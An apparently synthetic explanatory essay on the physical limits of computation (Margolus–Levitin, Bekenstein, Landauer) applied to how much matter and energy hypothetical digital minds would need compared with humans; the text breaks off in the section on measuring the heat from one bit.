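# How Much Matter and Space Digital Minds Need: Physical Limits of Computation and Fair Shares with Humans

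## The question: how much matter a digital mind needs compared with a person

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware instead of in a living brain. Digital minds remain largely hypothetical, but philosophers have begun to ask what people would owe to them if they had interests that matter morally. Part of that question is how to divide physical resources, since computers need space, power, metal and silicon, while people need food, shelter and room to move. Where the two compete for the same land or copper, how much each should get depends partly on how much each needs.

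In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources" a super-beneficiary. The idea comes from the "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick invented as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything for it. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could outdo humans, including faster thought, more intense pleasure and a lower cost of living. They expect computer hardware to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body, and they point out that virtual goods tend to cost less than houses and transport. A resource that does a little good for one human might then do a great deal of good for many digital minds, which would give those minds the stronger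 claim to it.

In their illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would keep ten digital minds running for a year. That is 120 mind-months for the energy of one human-month, so the human needs 120 times as much energy per month. The advantage ratio is the amount a human needs divided by the amount a digital mind needs, measured in the same unit. Here it is 120, and any value above 1 means that the digital mind needs less.

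The figure of 120 is hypothetical. Later in the same paper, Shulman and Bostrom use a different example, a year of life for a digital mind against a day for a human, which would make the ratio 365. The example behind the 120 also leaves out matter. A computer could use little energy and still be heavy or bulky, or it could do a great deal of computation in a small, hot block. A digital mind might therefore need less energy than a person but more matter or space, or the reverse.

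### Operations, energy and reusable matter

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and an operation is one elementary logical step, such as combining two bits into a third. A computer's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, and its efficiency is the number it performs per joule of energy. A watt is one joule per second. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a preprint on how much computing a civilisation's energy could support, Sharma (2026) takes 10^12 (a million million) operations per joule as a fair figure for AI hardware in real use. At that efficiency, a machine drawing 1,000 watts performs 10^15 operations per second.

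Brain estimates and chip specifications count floating-point operations, which are sums and products of numbers in a kind of scientific notation. Physical limits apply to elementary steps and single bits. Each floating-point operation takes many elementary steps, so counting these operations understates the number of steps that the limits govern. The number of steps per operation depends on the precision of the numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists peak speeds for Nvidia's B200 AI chip of 1.8 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 4 × 10^13 on 64-bit numbers, a 450-fold difference within one 1,000-watt chip.

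Energy and matter also differ in that a chip turns the energy it uses into heat, which cannot do the same work again, but the chip itself can be reused. Shulman and Bostrom note that when someone deletes a digital mind, a copy of the newest edition can take over its hardware at once, so a single machine might host thousands of short lives in succession. Kilograms per mind then becomes an almost meaningless measure, because it shrinks as the lives get shorter.

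The kilogram-year, which is one kilogram occupied for one year, avoids this problem. If a ten-kilogram computer runs one mind for five years and then another for five, each mind uses 50 kilogram-years, or ten for each year it runs. A 70-kilogram person uses 70 kilogram-years a year in body mass alone.

The unit also works for minds that run fast. Shulman and Bostrom, following the economist Robin Hanson, expect that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, at least up to speeds well beyond the human. A mind running ten times faster would occupy ten times the kilograms but live ten subjective years in each calendar year, so its kilogram-years per subjective year would stay about the same. The hardware can be reused only for so long. Shiller puts the working life of a leading AI chip at five to eight years, after which the atoms remain but turning them into a new chip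 takes energy.

A digital mind needs matter to store its memories and present state, as well as to run quickly. A paused mind could use almost no energy but would still take up just as much matter, because its stored bits occupy hardware. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

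### The reference mind

The number of operations a mind needs is very uncertain, so every figure for kilograms per mind is uncertain too. Several later studies start from the estimate in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith considered four methods of estimating how many floating-point operations per second would be enough to perform cognitive tasks as well as the brain does.

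The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that one of the simplest models of a firing neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. Modeling all the neurons this way would take roughly 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 operations per second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the ion channels in the cell membrane, can take 1,000 operations per millisecond or more, which raises the total to nearly 10^17. Both totals leave out the synapses, the junctions between neurons, which often account for most of the computation. Carlsmith judged a range from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible using this method.

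Carlsmith gave less weight to the functional method, which starts with a part of the nervous system whose job existing programs can approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The retina may be a poor sample of the rest, and nobody is sure what all of the visual cortex does. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound. Erasing a bit must give off a minimum amount of heat, so a brain with a fixed energy budget can erase only so many. He touched only briefly on the communication method, which infers computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain.

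Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. A cleverly built system might need far less than the brain's own way of working suggests, so 10^15 is not a minimum. Carlsmith also denies that it is the brain's "equivalent" in any unique sense. He assumed ample memory and bandwidth, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

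In this report, a reference mind is a digital mind that needs 10^15 operations per second. It is a standard for comparing hardware, and no one has shown that any actual mind needs that amount.

Later estimates mostly match Carlsmith's figure or exceed it. Shiller uses the same figure as his human benchmark. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it by one to two orders of magnitude, to about 3 × 10^16, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Sharma uses 10^16, with a range from 10^15 to 10^17. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a still higher estimate, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18, but it assumes that neurons fire at their fastest possible rate. Real neurons fire far less often on average, so this estimate is closer to the brain's maximum capacity than to the computation a digital mind would need.

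Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirements "radically uncertain" and cite a range from 10^15 to 10^30 that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. That range is for emulating a brain, which is harder than the task Carlsmith considered because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's inner workings at some chosen level of detail as well as its performance. The computation required rises steeply as the detail gets finer.

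Estimates of the matter a digital mind needs vary as widely as estimates of the computation it needs. If a reference mind needed one kilogram of a given kind of hardware, a mind at the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range would need ten grams and a mind at the top would need 100 kilograms, more than most people weigh. A mind that needed 10^30 operations per second would require a trillion tonnes.

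### What counts as part of a mind

Sharma gives about 20 watts for the human cortex and about 1,000 watts for a B200 chip. At his figure of 10^12 operations per joule, one chip would run one reference mind. Dividing the brain's power by the chip's gives an advantage ratio of 0.02, so the human uses one-fiftieth as much energy.

The human side can also be counted more broadly, to include the energy used for heating, transport, industry and everything else. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, or roughly 2,500 watts for each of 8.1 billion people. That is 2.5 times the power of the same bare chip, so the digital mind now appears to need less power than the person. The person and the chip are the same in both comparisons, and only the accounting boundary, the line around everything that counts as belonging to a mind, has changed.

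The machine's energy overheads have to be counted too. According to Sharma, a data centre typically draws 1.2 to 1.5 watts for every watt that reaches its computers, with the rest going to uses such as cooling and power conversion. That brings the chip's total to between 1,200 and 1,500 watts. A power station that burns fuel often loses more than half of the fuel's energy before any electricity leaves the site, and counting this loss alone could push the ratio below 1 again. The energy used to make the chip also has to be included.

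A comparison between a person and a digital mind has to draw the same boundary around both. It can compare the brain with the chip, the body with the rack of equipment around the chip, or everything that keeps a person alive with everything that keeps the machine running. All three comparisons are legitimate, though they suit different questions. Comparing a bare chip with a person plus a house and a farm is not, because it counts the supporting equipment on only one side. The boundary matters for mass and volume too, since a chip makes up only a small part of the mass of its rack, much as a brain does of a body.

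### Operations do not measure well-being

No accepted formula converts operations into well-being. Shiller treats the number of individuals, the amount of cognitive work and the scale of welfare as separate quantities, and warns that one can grow without the others growing in proportion. He imagines digital minds in 2045 sharing 10^24 operations per second. That much computing could run one enormous mind or a hundred billion minds at 10^13 each.

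Digital minds might need much less computation than the reference mind. Much of the human brain regulates the body or handles fine detail in sensation and movement, and people born with only one hemisphere can live normal lives, so Shiller suggests that the parts needed for having a mind at all might come to 10^13 or 10^14 operations per second. He also makes an estimate based on a language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. It takes about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of a word. If 100 tokens stand for one second of mental life, that comes to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second, about 1/700 of the reference mind. Shiller suggests that a well-built system of that size might have a mind, though he does not claim that Llama-2 has one.

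Minds might also be much larger, and whether size pays is an open question. Shulman and Bostrom reason as follows. If welfare grows more slowly than the cost of a mind, a given stock of resources yields the most welfare as a vast number of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster than cost, a few giant minds do better. Human-sized minds come out best only if the relationship happens to have a kink near the human scale, which they find a little suspicious. On some theories size may hardly matter at all. Where well-being consists in getting what one prefers, an engineer could build a mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist, and satisfying it costs nothing. (Some philosophers refuse to count preferences like that one.)

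Even if a digital mind needs little matter to run, we need a further assumption about welfare to conclude that a kilogram does more good supporting that mind than supporting a human life. Physics does not provide that assumption.

### A minimum for each mind, no cap on the total

If a kilogram of matter can perform at most R operations per second and a mind needs C operations per second, the mind needs at least C/R kilograms. Quantum theory implies a ceiling of this kind. With an invented ceiling of 10^18, a reference mind that needs 10^15 operations per second would need at least one gram, and a tonne of matter could hold up to a million of them.

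Even if each digital mind needs only a gram of matter, it does not follow that nearly everything would be left for everyone else, because the total also depends on how many minds there are. If the limit on computation were a thousand times higher, the minimum would fall to a milligram, and the same tonne would have room for a billion minds, each with its own claim. Shulman and Bostrom argue that as cheap copying makes digital populations grow, claims to public support become "effectively insatiable", and an equal stipend for every mind would have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

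The floor also doesn't limit how much matter a single mind could put to good use. Extra hardware adds speed, so a digital mind with a kilogram could live through far more subjective time than one with a gram, and it might have reason to want the kilogram. The calculation doesn't cap the total. The finite amount of matter within reach does, but that cap is very high. People and digital minds would have to agree on any lower cap, either by restricting copying or by fixing shares in advance. Shulman and Bostrom, for example, discuss a split that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

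## Ceilings from quantum theory and gravity on computation per kilogram and per cubic metre

The smallest mass that could run a digital mind depends on how many operations per second a kilogram of matter can perform. Physicists have proposed ceilings on that number since the 1960s. The best-known ones rest on two ideas, that mass is a form of energy (E = mc²) and that, in quantum theory, a system's energy limits how fast it can change. One kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in 75 minutes.

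### Bremermann's limit

The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a ceiling in 1962. He imagined a self-contained machine that could put its whole mass to use as energy, and he took the limit on its speed from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. On his reading, a signal that lasts a time t has an energy that is uncertain by about h/t, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). Marking one bit in that time then takes an energy of at least h/t, so a machine with energy E can handle at most E/h bits per second. Putting in E = mc² and dividing by the mass gives

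c²/h ≈ 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram.

Cryptographers use this figure to decide how long a secret key needs to be. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit and checking one key per operation, could test every 256-bit key in about two minutes. Testing every 512-bit key would take close to 10^72 years.

*Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, describes the use of the uncertainty principle in Bremermann's derivation as largely disputed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd reports critics' objections that Bremermann had misread the principle and ignored the fact that several quantum states can share one energy. The principle means that a system whose energy has a spread ΔE needs a minimum time to reach a state that a measurement can distinguish from its initial one. It does not mean that measuring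 an energy to within h/t takes a time t, an idea that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm refuted in 1961.

Bremermann's answer is still about the right size. Planck's constant converts energies into rates, so a limit built from energy and Planck's constant alone is E/h times some ordinary number, which the later work changed.

### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Two quantum states are orthogonal if a single measurement can always tell them apart. The 0 and 1 of a reliable bit are orthogonal, so flipping the bit takes at least as long as the fastest possible change between orthogonal states. In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm found that this change takes at least h/4ΔE, where h is Planck's constant and ΔE is the spread in the system's energy. But a system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread, so their formula doesn't limit the speed of a machine with a fixed amount of energy.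 In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a minimum time that depends only on the average energy.

Their proof is short. A quantum state is a mixture of energy levels E_1, E_2 and so on, with weights p_1, p_2 and so on that add up to 1. Energies count upwards from the lowest level. Each component turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy, and the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

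S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ), where ħ = h/2π.

The overlap starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the state has become orthogonal to the original. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to each component, with x = E_n t/ħ, and taking the weighted average gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S,

where E is the average energy and Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap. At the moment of orthogonality both parts are zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and so t ≥ h/4E.

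Some systems reach this minimum. An equal superposition of the lowest level and a level at 2E evolves into an orthogonal state in h/4E, then returns in the same time. It makes 4E/h changes per second, or 6 × 10^33 for each joule. The modern figure is four times Bremermann's because the theorem gives 4E/h where he had E/h. For one kilogram, the limit is 4c²/h, or 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

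A system that passes through a long series of mutually orthogonal states can change state at only half that rate. Margolus and Levitin showed that the limit then approaches 2E/h, or 3 × 10^33 changes per second per joule. For a kilogram, this is 2.7 × 10^50 changes per second, twice Bremermann's figure. Lloyd's higher number applies to a machine made of many simple gates, each flipping back and forth between two states.

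The total number of operations per second doesn't depend on how the machine divides its energy among its gates, so a designer can choose a few fast gates or many slow ones. If N gates share the energy E equally, each has E/N and runs N times slower than a single gate with all of it, so the N gates together perform as many operations per second as the single gate.

A working computer may not be able to get near the maximum set by the theorem. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024), a study of how the clock inside a quantum computer limits its speed, points out that a useful computer needs far more structure than a system that only passes through orthogonal states in step with its gates.

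### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd applied the theorem to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that works as fast and stores as much as physics permits. Its speed is the 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second already derived. To find its memory, he counted the distinct states that the same energy could take within a litre. A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Its entropy is also proportional to the logarithm of W, so memory is greatest when entropy is greatest.

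Finding the exact maximum would take a complete theory of particles and gravity, which nobody has. Lloyd estimated it by treating the whole kilogram as light trapped in the litre. For light in a volume V at temperature T, the energy is

E = π²V(kT)⁴ / 15ħ³c³,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, and the entropy is 4E/3T. Setting E to 9 × 10^16 joules gives a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 K and a memory of 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Adding further kinds of particle would change the result very little, since multiplying the number of kinds by 10,000 raises the memory only tenfold.

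All the matter in such a machine would have turned into energy, and Lloyd compares a typical state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Each bit could flip about 10^19 times a second, or some ten billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to cross the machine. Because no signal could cross faster, the machine's parts would have to work almost independently.

Errors would be a worse problem. A computer has to erase the wrong bits it produces, and erasing a bit gives off heat (Landauer's principle). Even if the ultimate laptop radiated those bits away as fast as a surface at its temperature can, it could tolerate no more than about one error in 10^10 operations. Radiating that fast would require 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, to flow through a machine the size of a milk carton. Lloyd took this as a reason to run such a machine well below its top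 speed.

Ordinary computers fall so far short because nearly all of their energy is locked in the mass of their particles, where it does no computing, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. The theorem's limit can be reached when counting only the energy that takes part in the computation. In quantum computers based on nuclear magnetic resonance, a single atomic nucleus stores a bit and flips as fast as its energy in the magnetic field allows, but that energy is tiny compared with the energy in the mass of the nucleus.

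Lloyd also made an estimate for matter that stays solid. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, each bit could change about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. The theorem gives the same total. Chemical bonds have energies of around one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), so 10^25 atoms with one electronvolt each have 1.6 million joules in total. At 6 × 10^33 operations per second per joule, that allows about 10^40 operations per second.

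This second route shows how generous the figure of 5.4 × 10^50 is. Margolus and Levitin note that a system's energy should be counted from the lowest energy it can reach. A block of copper can't normally turn its own atoms into light, so almost none of its mass counts. Lloyd could include all the mass only because he allowed matter to form black holes and evaporate.

### A mind lighter than an electron

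The reference mind needs 10^15 operations per second. At 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram, its minimum mass is 1.8 × 10^-36 kg, about two millionths of the mass of an electron. At the rate for solid matter, the minimum is 10^-25 kg, roughly the mass of one iron atom.

| Operations per second needed | Minimum mass, all matter turned into energy | Minimum mass, solid matter |
|---|---|---|
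| 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^-38 kg | 10^-27 kg |
| 10^15 (reference mind) | 1.8 × 10^-36 kg | 10^-25 kg |
| 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^-30 kg | 10^-19 kg |
| 10^30 | 1.8 × 10^-21 kg | 10^-10 kg |

Uncertainty about what a mind needs makes no practical difference at this scale. At the quantum ceiling, even the most demanding estimate for emulating a brain, shown in the last row, would require less mass than a ribosome, one of the small structures that build proteins inside a cell. Brain estimates count floating-point operations while the theorem counts elementary steps, but this difference also matters little here. If each floating-point operation took 10,000 steps, the reference mind would still be lighter than an electron.

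Part of an electron could not store a mind's memories. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind has to store 10^16 bits. At one bit per nucleus it needs 10^-9 kg, or one microgram, which is 10^16 times the minimum that its speed requires. Even in Lloyd's ball of light it needs 5 × 10^-16 kg. At these extremes, storage requires far more mass than speed does, but a microgram is still far too little to limit anyone's share.

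### Computing with very little energy

The speed figures all assume that each operation takes the machine to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a quantum computer can work without each operation doing so.

He starts with an ordinary quantum program, a list of G elementary steps, or gates, that act on the data in order. He then adds a counter and a fixed interaction, based on a design by the physicist Richard Feynman, that moves the counter forward by one whenever the next gate acts. The interaction can also move the counter back and undo the gate. The machine then behaves like a particle sliding along a line, where the particle's position is the number of gates that have acted so far.

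Quantum theory lets a particle start spread over many positions, and Jordan starts it as a broad wave covering about G of them. A broad, smooth wave has very little energy, and in his design both the average energy and its spread shrink in proportion to 1/G². A wave that wide would normally cover positions where part of the program had already run, so the starting state would include some of the computation. To avoid this, he puts a long stretch of idle steps before the program, where the wave starts with nothing computed, and another after it, where the wave arrives with everything computed.

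As the wave moves from one end to the other, it passes through only about three mutually orthogonal states, however long the program is. Running all G gates therefore takes about the minimum time the theorem allows for flipping a single bit. The theorem still holds, but the number of distinguishable states per second no longer equals the number of operations per second. In a worked example where each idle stretch is twice as long as the program, a measurement at the end finds the finished answer at least 88 per cent of the time.

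Such a machine still applies its gates in the right order. Its energy is so low that the timing of each gate is extremely uncertain, but the timings all shift together.

However, if the forces between its parts have a fixed strength, Jordan's basic machine gets slower as the program gets longer. It beats the supposed limit only because its energy falls faster than its speed. A second version keeps its speed constant while the spread of its energy shrinks. For speed to grow without limit at fixed energy, the forces between the parts would have to grow with the length of the program. Jordan left open whether any design could avoid this, and he knew of no proof that such a machine could work reliably despite noise.

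So 5.4 × 10^50 is not a proven maximum for every kind of computation a kilogram could do, but Jordan's construction does not show how to get more out of a kilogram. He counts only energy above the lowest state, which leaves out the mass of the parts, and his basic counter needs one qubit (a quantum bit) for every step. In the constant-speed version, a program ten times as long runs no faster but needs a counter about ten times as large. Once the counter outweighs the rest of the machine, the operations per second per kilogram of hardware fall to about a tenth. Jordan also describes a compressed counter whose size grows only as the square root of the program's length, but each interaction then has to link six qubits at once, and he could not keep the linked qubits close together.

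Jordan doubts that computation can be arbitrarily fast, and suggests that a limit might come from the spacing between qubits. If qubits must be some minimum distance apart and no signal travels faster than light, a gate between two neighbours takes at least as long as light needs to cross the gap. For ρ qubits per cubic metre and a signal speed v, the gap is about 1/ρ^(1/3), so each gate takes at least about 1/(ρ^(1/3) v). Multiplying the number of qubits by the maximum rate of each gives a ceiling of roughly ρ^(4/3) v operations per second per cubic metre.

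With one qubit in every cube 0.2 nanometres across, about the spacing of atoms in a solid, that ceiling is around 10^47. A reference mind would need at least 10^-32 cubic metres, roughly a thousandth of the space one atom takes up. This limit applies to volume and depends on how tightly information can be packed. It doesn't depend on energy, so it holds despite Jordan's argument.

Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives a simpler counterexample. A machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s, counts the 1s, and divides the count by 2n. It must then name either 0 or n, choosing one that is not the remainder. If the remainder is neither, both answers are right. A conventional computer has to flip at least one bit for every 1 it reads. Sinitsyn uses the spin of a single particle and turns it by 1/n of a half-turn for each 1. A remainder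 of 0 leaves the spin pointing in its original direction and a remainder of n leaves it pointing the opposite way, so one measurement can distinguish the two cases. Each small turn needs only 1/n of the control energy of a full flip, so with a field of fixed strength the machine can count n times faster.

The task is narrow, but Sinitsyn estimated that existing trapped-ion hardware could process strings of about 10,000 digits this way. He was less convinced by Jordan's example, a machine that simulates a circuit of gates. He thought it might be unfair to compare a simulator with a complete algorithm, especially as nobody knew whether the simulator could correct its errors without using up the energy it had saved.

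Physicists still use the energy bound. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) state that a system with energy E above its lowest state can perform at most 2Et/πħ, or 4Et/h, logical operations in a time t. They define the physical cost of a computation by this formula and add that quantum computers reach the limit if E is the energy of the changing control pulses that drive the gates. Nasr (2026), an independent researcher, points out in the preprint *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* that the Margolus-Levitin theorem does not extend to systems under time-varying control, and cites Jordan for the point that average energy alone puts no upper limit on computing speed.

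The disagreement over control pulses matters less for a limit per kilogram if the mass counted includes the equipment that makes the pulses. Nothing outside a self-contained machine drives it, so the laws that govern it stay fixed, as the theorem requires. Jordan's objection remains, because his machine needs no outside control either. But his loophole may be of limited use to a digital mind. A mind that talks to people or moves a body has to produce distinguishable records as it goes, and the theorem limits how fast it can do so, even if much of the thinking in between escapes the limit.

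### The Bekenstein bound

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on the information a region can hold, based on a thought experiment about black holes. Suppose someone drops an object into a black hole much larger than the object. The object's entropy disappears from view. Under a version of the second law of thermodynamics that includes black holes, the hole's entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, must grow by at least as much. How much the area grows depends on the energy that falls in. If the object had too much entropy for its energy and size, total entropy would decrease, violating the law.

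For an object with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the resulting limit in bits is

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2).

If we write the energy as mc², this limit becomes 2.6 × 10^43 bits times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so it can hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

The limit grows with mass times radius, so it does not set a fixed number of bits per cubic metre. Scaling a ball of water up from one litre to one cubic metre makes its radius ten times larger and its mass a thousand times larger. This raises the total limit by a factor of 10,000 and the limit per cubic metre by a factor of ten. Packing more mass into the same ball also raises the limit, until the ball collapses into a black hole. This happens when a mass M fits inside a radius of 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant.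 For a one-litre ball, the mass required is 4.2 × 10^25 kg, about seven times the mass of the Earth.

| Ball | Mass | Most bits it can hold | Bits per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One litre of water | 1 kg | 1.6 × 10^42 | 1.6 × 10^45 |
| One cubic metre of water | 1,000 kg | 1.6 × 10^46 | 1.6 × 10^46 |
| One litre, on the point of collapse | 4.2 × 10^25 kg | 6.7 × 10^67 | 6.7 × 10^70 |
| One cubic metre, on the point of collapse | 4.2 × 10^26 kg | 6.7 × 10^69 | 6.7 × 10^69 |

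The volumes are those of an ordinary ball with the given radius, because Euclidean geometry does not apply inside a black hole. At the point of collapse, the number of bits is proportional to the surface area, at about 10^69 per square metre. A bigger ball has less surface for its volume, so the number of bits per cubic metre falls as the ball grows, whereas for water it rose. The maximum mass per cubic metre also falls with size, which lowers the maximum computing speed per cubic metre. The ceiling for one cubic metre therefore depends on the size of the whole machine and how much mass it contains.

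Jordan considered combining the area limit with the speed of light to get an ultimate value for his ceiling on speed per volume. He did not propose one, because it is not clear that parts still have definite distances between them where gravity and quantum theory both matter.

The Bekenstein bound is very loose for an ordinary kilogram. Lloyd's thermodynamic estimate for the same litre was 2.1 × 10^31 bits, about eleven orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein limit of 1.6 × 10^42. The Bekenstein limit is proportional to energy times radius, while Lloyd's figure, the memory of hot light, is proportional to that product raised to the power of three-quarters. The two are therefore close only for tiny objects with very little energy, and the gap widens as objects get bigger. For anything like a computer, the thermodynamic estimate is the one to use, though even it assumes matter as hot as an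 explosion.

### How far the bound has a proof

Bekenstein's argument depended on black holes, and other physicists disputed it for decades, partly because nobody could define the entropy S, E and R exactly. In quantum theory even empty space fluctuates, and the fluctuations along the edge of a sharply bounded region have infinite entropy. A particle also extends faintly beyond any boundary drawn around it. Physicists could not agree whether R should be the radius of the enclosing sphere or the object's shortest dimension.

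They also worried about the number of kinds of particle. If nature had a million kinds, a single particle could store information by being one kind instead of another, without using extra energy. With enough kinds, the information would exceed any limit based on energy and size.

Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, dealt with both problems, building on work by Marolf, Minic and Ross. He took the entropy of a region and subtracted the entropy it would have if empty. The infinities cancel, leaving a finite difference ΔS. He replaced the product of energy and radius with a quantity K, which gives energy more weight the further it lies from the boundary, and subtracted its empty-space value to get ΔK. For an object well inside a flat boundary, ΔK is approximately 2πER/ħc, as in Bekenstein's formula. For an object at the centre of a sphere, ΔK is half that in some theories,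 which makes the limit stricter.

The bound is now ΔS ≤ ΔK. The difference ΔK − ΔS equals the relative entropy, which measures how easily someone could tell the region from empty space. Relative entropy is never negative, so the bound holds. It still holds with extra kinds of particle, because they also add to the fluctuations of empty space. Past a certain point, a particle of an unusual kind becomes hard to distinguish from those fluctuations, and the information it adds levels off.

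Casini had treated space as a fine grid to keep the quantities finite. Longo and Xu later gave a fully rigorous proof without the grid, as *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) recounts. The same review notes as a drawback that both sides of Casini's inequality can be negative, which is odd for an amount of information. Blanco and Casini later found a form in which neither side can be negative. Another review, *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2018), credits Casini with solving the decades-old problem of stating the bound sharply. According to *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013), the bound in this form follows from quantum mechanics and special relativity alone, without black holes, and applies to regions of any shape.

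*What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes Casini's version of the bound as widely accepted, but notes that it does not fully capture Bekenstein's idea of a limit set by a region's size and energy, and that other versions remain possible. Casini concluded that the bound adds no new restriction to existing quantum theory. His proof also assumes a fixed, flat space. If an object is heavy enough to bend the space around it, the proof's comparison with the same region when empty no longer makes sense. The proof easily covers a one-kilogram computer, but not the last two rows of the table, which rest on the theory of black-hole entropy instead.

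### Mass and room are partly interchangeable

Lloyd also calculated what would happen if the kilogram became a black hole. Its radius would be 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. It would still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, since its energy would be the same, but its memory would shrink to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes. It would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most about 10^32 operations. Knowing whether anyone could program such an object and read the answer from its radiation would require a theory of quantum gravity, which does not exist yet. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that exactly half of a black hole's energy is available for computation, which is a small correction at this scale.

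In Lloyd's model, compressing a kilogram of matter reduces its memory but doesn't change its maximum speed. Hot light of mass M and volume V can store a number of bits proportional to M^(3/4) V^(1/4), so a kilogram spread through ten cubic metres could store ten times as much as a kilogram in one litre. Halving the machine's mass and giving it eight times the volume would preserve its memory but halve its maximum speed. At this limit, the minimum mass for a mind with a given amount to remember therefore depends on the volume available, and vice versa.

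## The heat cost of erasing information: theory, laboratory tests and reversible computing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy that a computer turns into heat when it erases a bit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed it in 1961. The quantum limits on speed depend instead on how much energy a computer contains, and the computer can reuse that energy for its next operation.

### Landauer's principle

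A step in a computation is logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input. Resetting a bit to 0 is the simplest example, since the bit ends up as 0 whatever it was before. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, explain why this has to produce heat. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. After the reset it has only one possible state, so its entropy is zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain that entropy by absorbing heat equal to T times the gain, which gives

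Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 K, about room temperature, erasing a bit releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat, whatever the memory is made of. The minimum is lower for an unreliable reset, because some uncertainty about the bit remains afterwards. It is 0.49 kT for a reset that works 95 per cent of the time, compared with 0.69 kT for one that always works.

If the reference mind erased one bit per operation, it would erase 10^15 bits a second and give off at least 2.9 microwatts of heat at 300 K. At 4 K, the temperature of liquid helium, the minimum is 38 nanowatts. On Earth, cooling the machine doesn't reduce the minimum total heat, because even a perfect refrigerator in a 300 K room needs 74 joules of work to pump one joule out of a machine at 4 K. The room therefore still receives 75 times 38 nanowatts, or 2.9 microwatts. Running the machine cold reduces the total only where the surroundings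 are cold too. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg 1999) gives the minimum energy in deep space, at about 3 K, as 2.9 × 10^-23 joules per bit.

In practice, an arithmetic operation erases far more than one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random and the machine then discards them, the gate loses about 1.2 bits. Numbers in a common 16-bit format have 11 significant binary digits. Multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes 121 AND gates and about a hundred one-digit additions. An ordinary chip overwrites all the intermediate results and rounds the 22-digit product to 11 digits.

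If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the minimum power for the reference mind rises to 2.9 milliwatts. AI hardware needs 1,000 watts for the same work, about 350,000 times as much.

### Measuring the heat from one bit

No thermometer can detect 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat in a drop of water, so experimenters calculate it from the path of a small particle and the forces on it. This calculation excludes the far larger amount of energy used by their lasers and computers.

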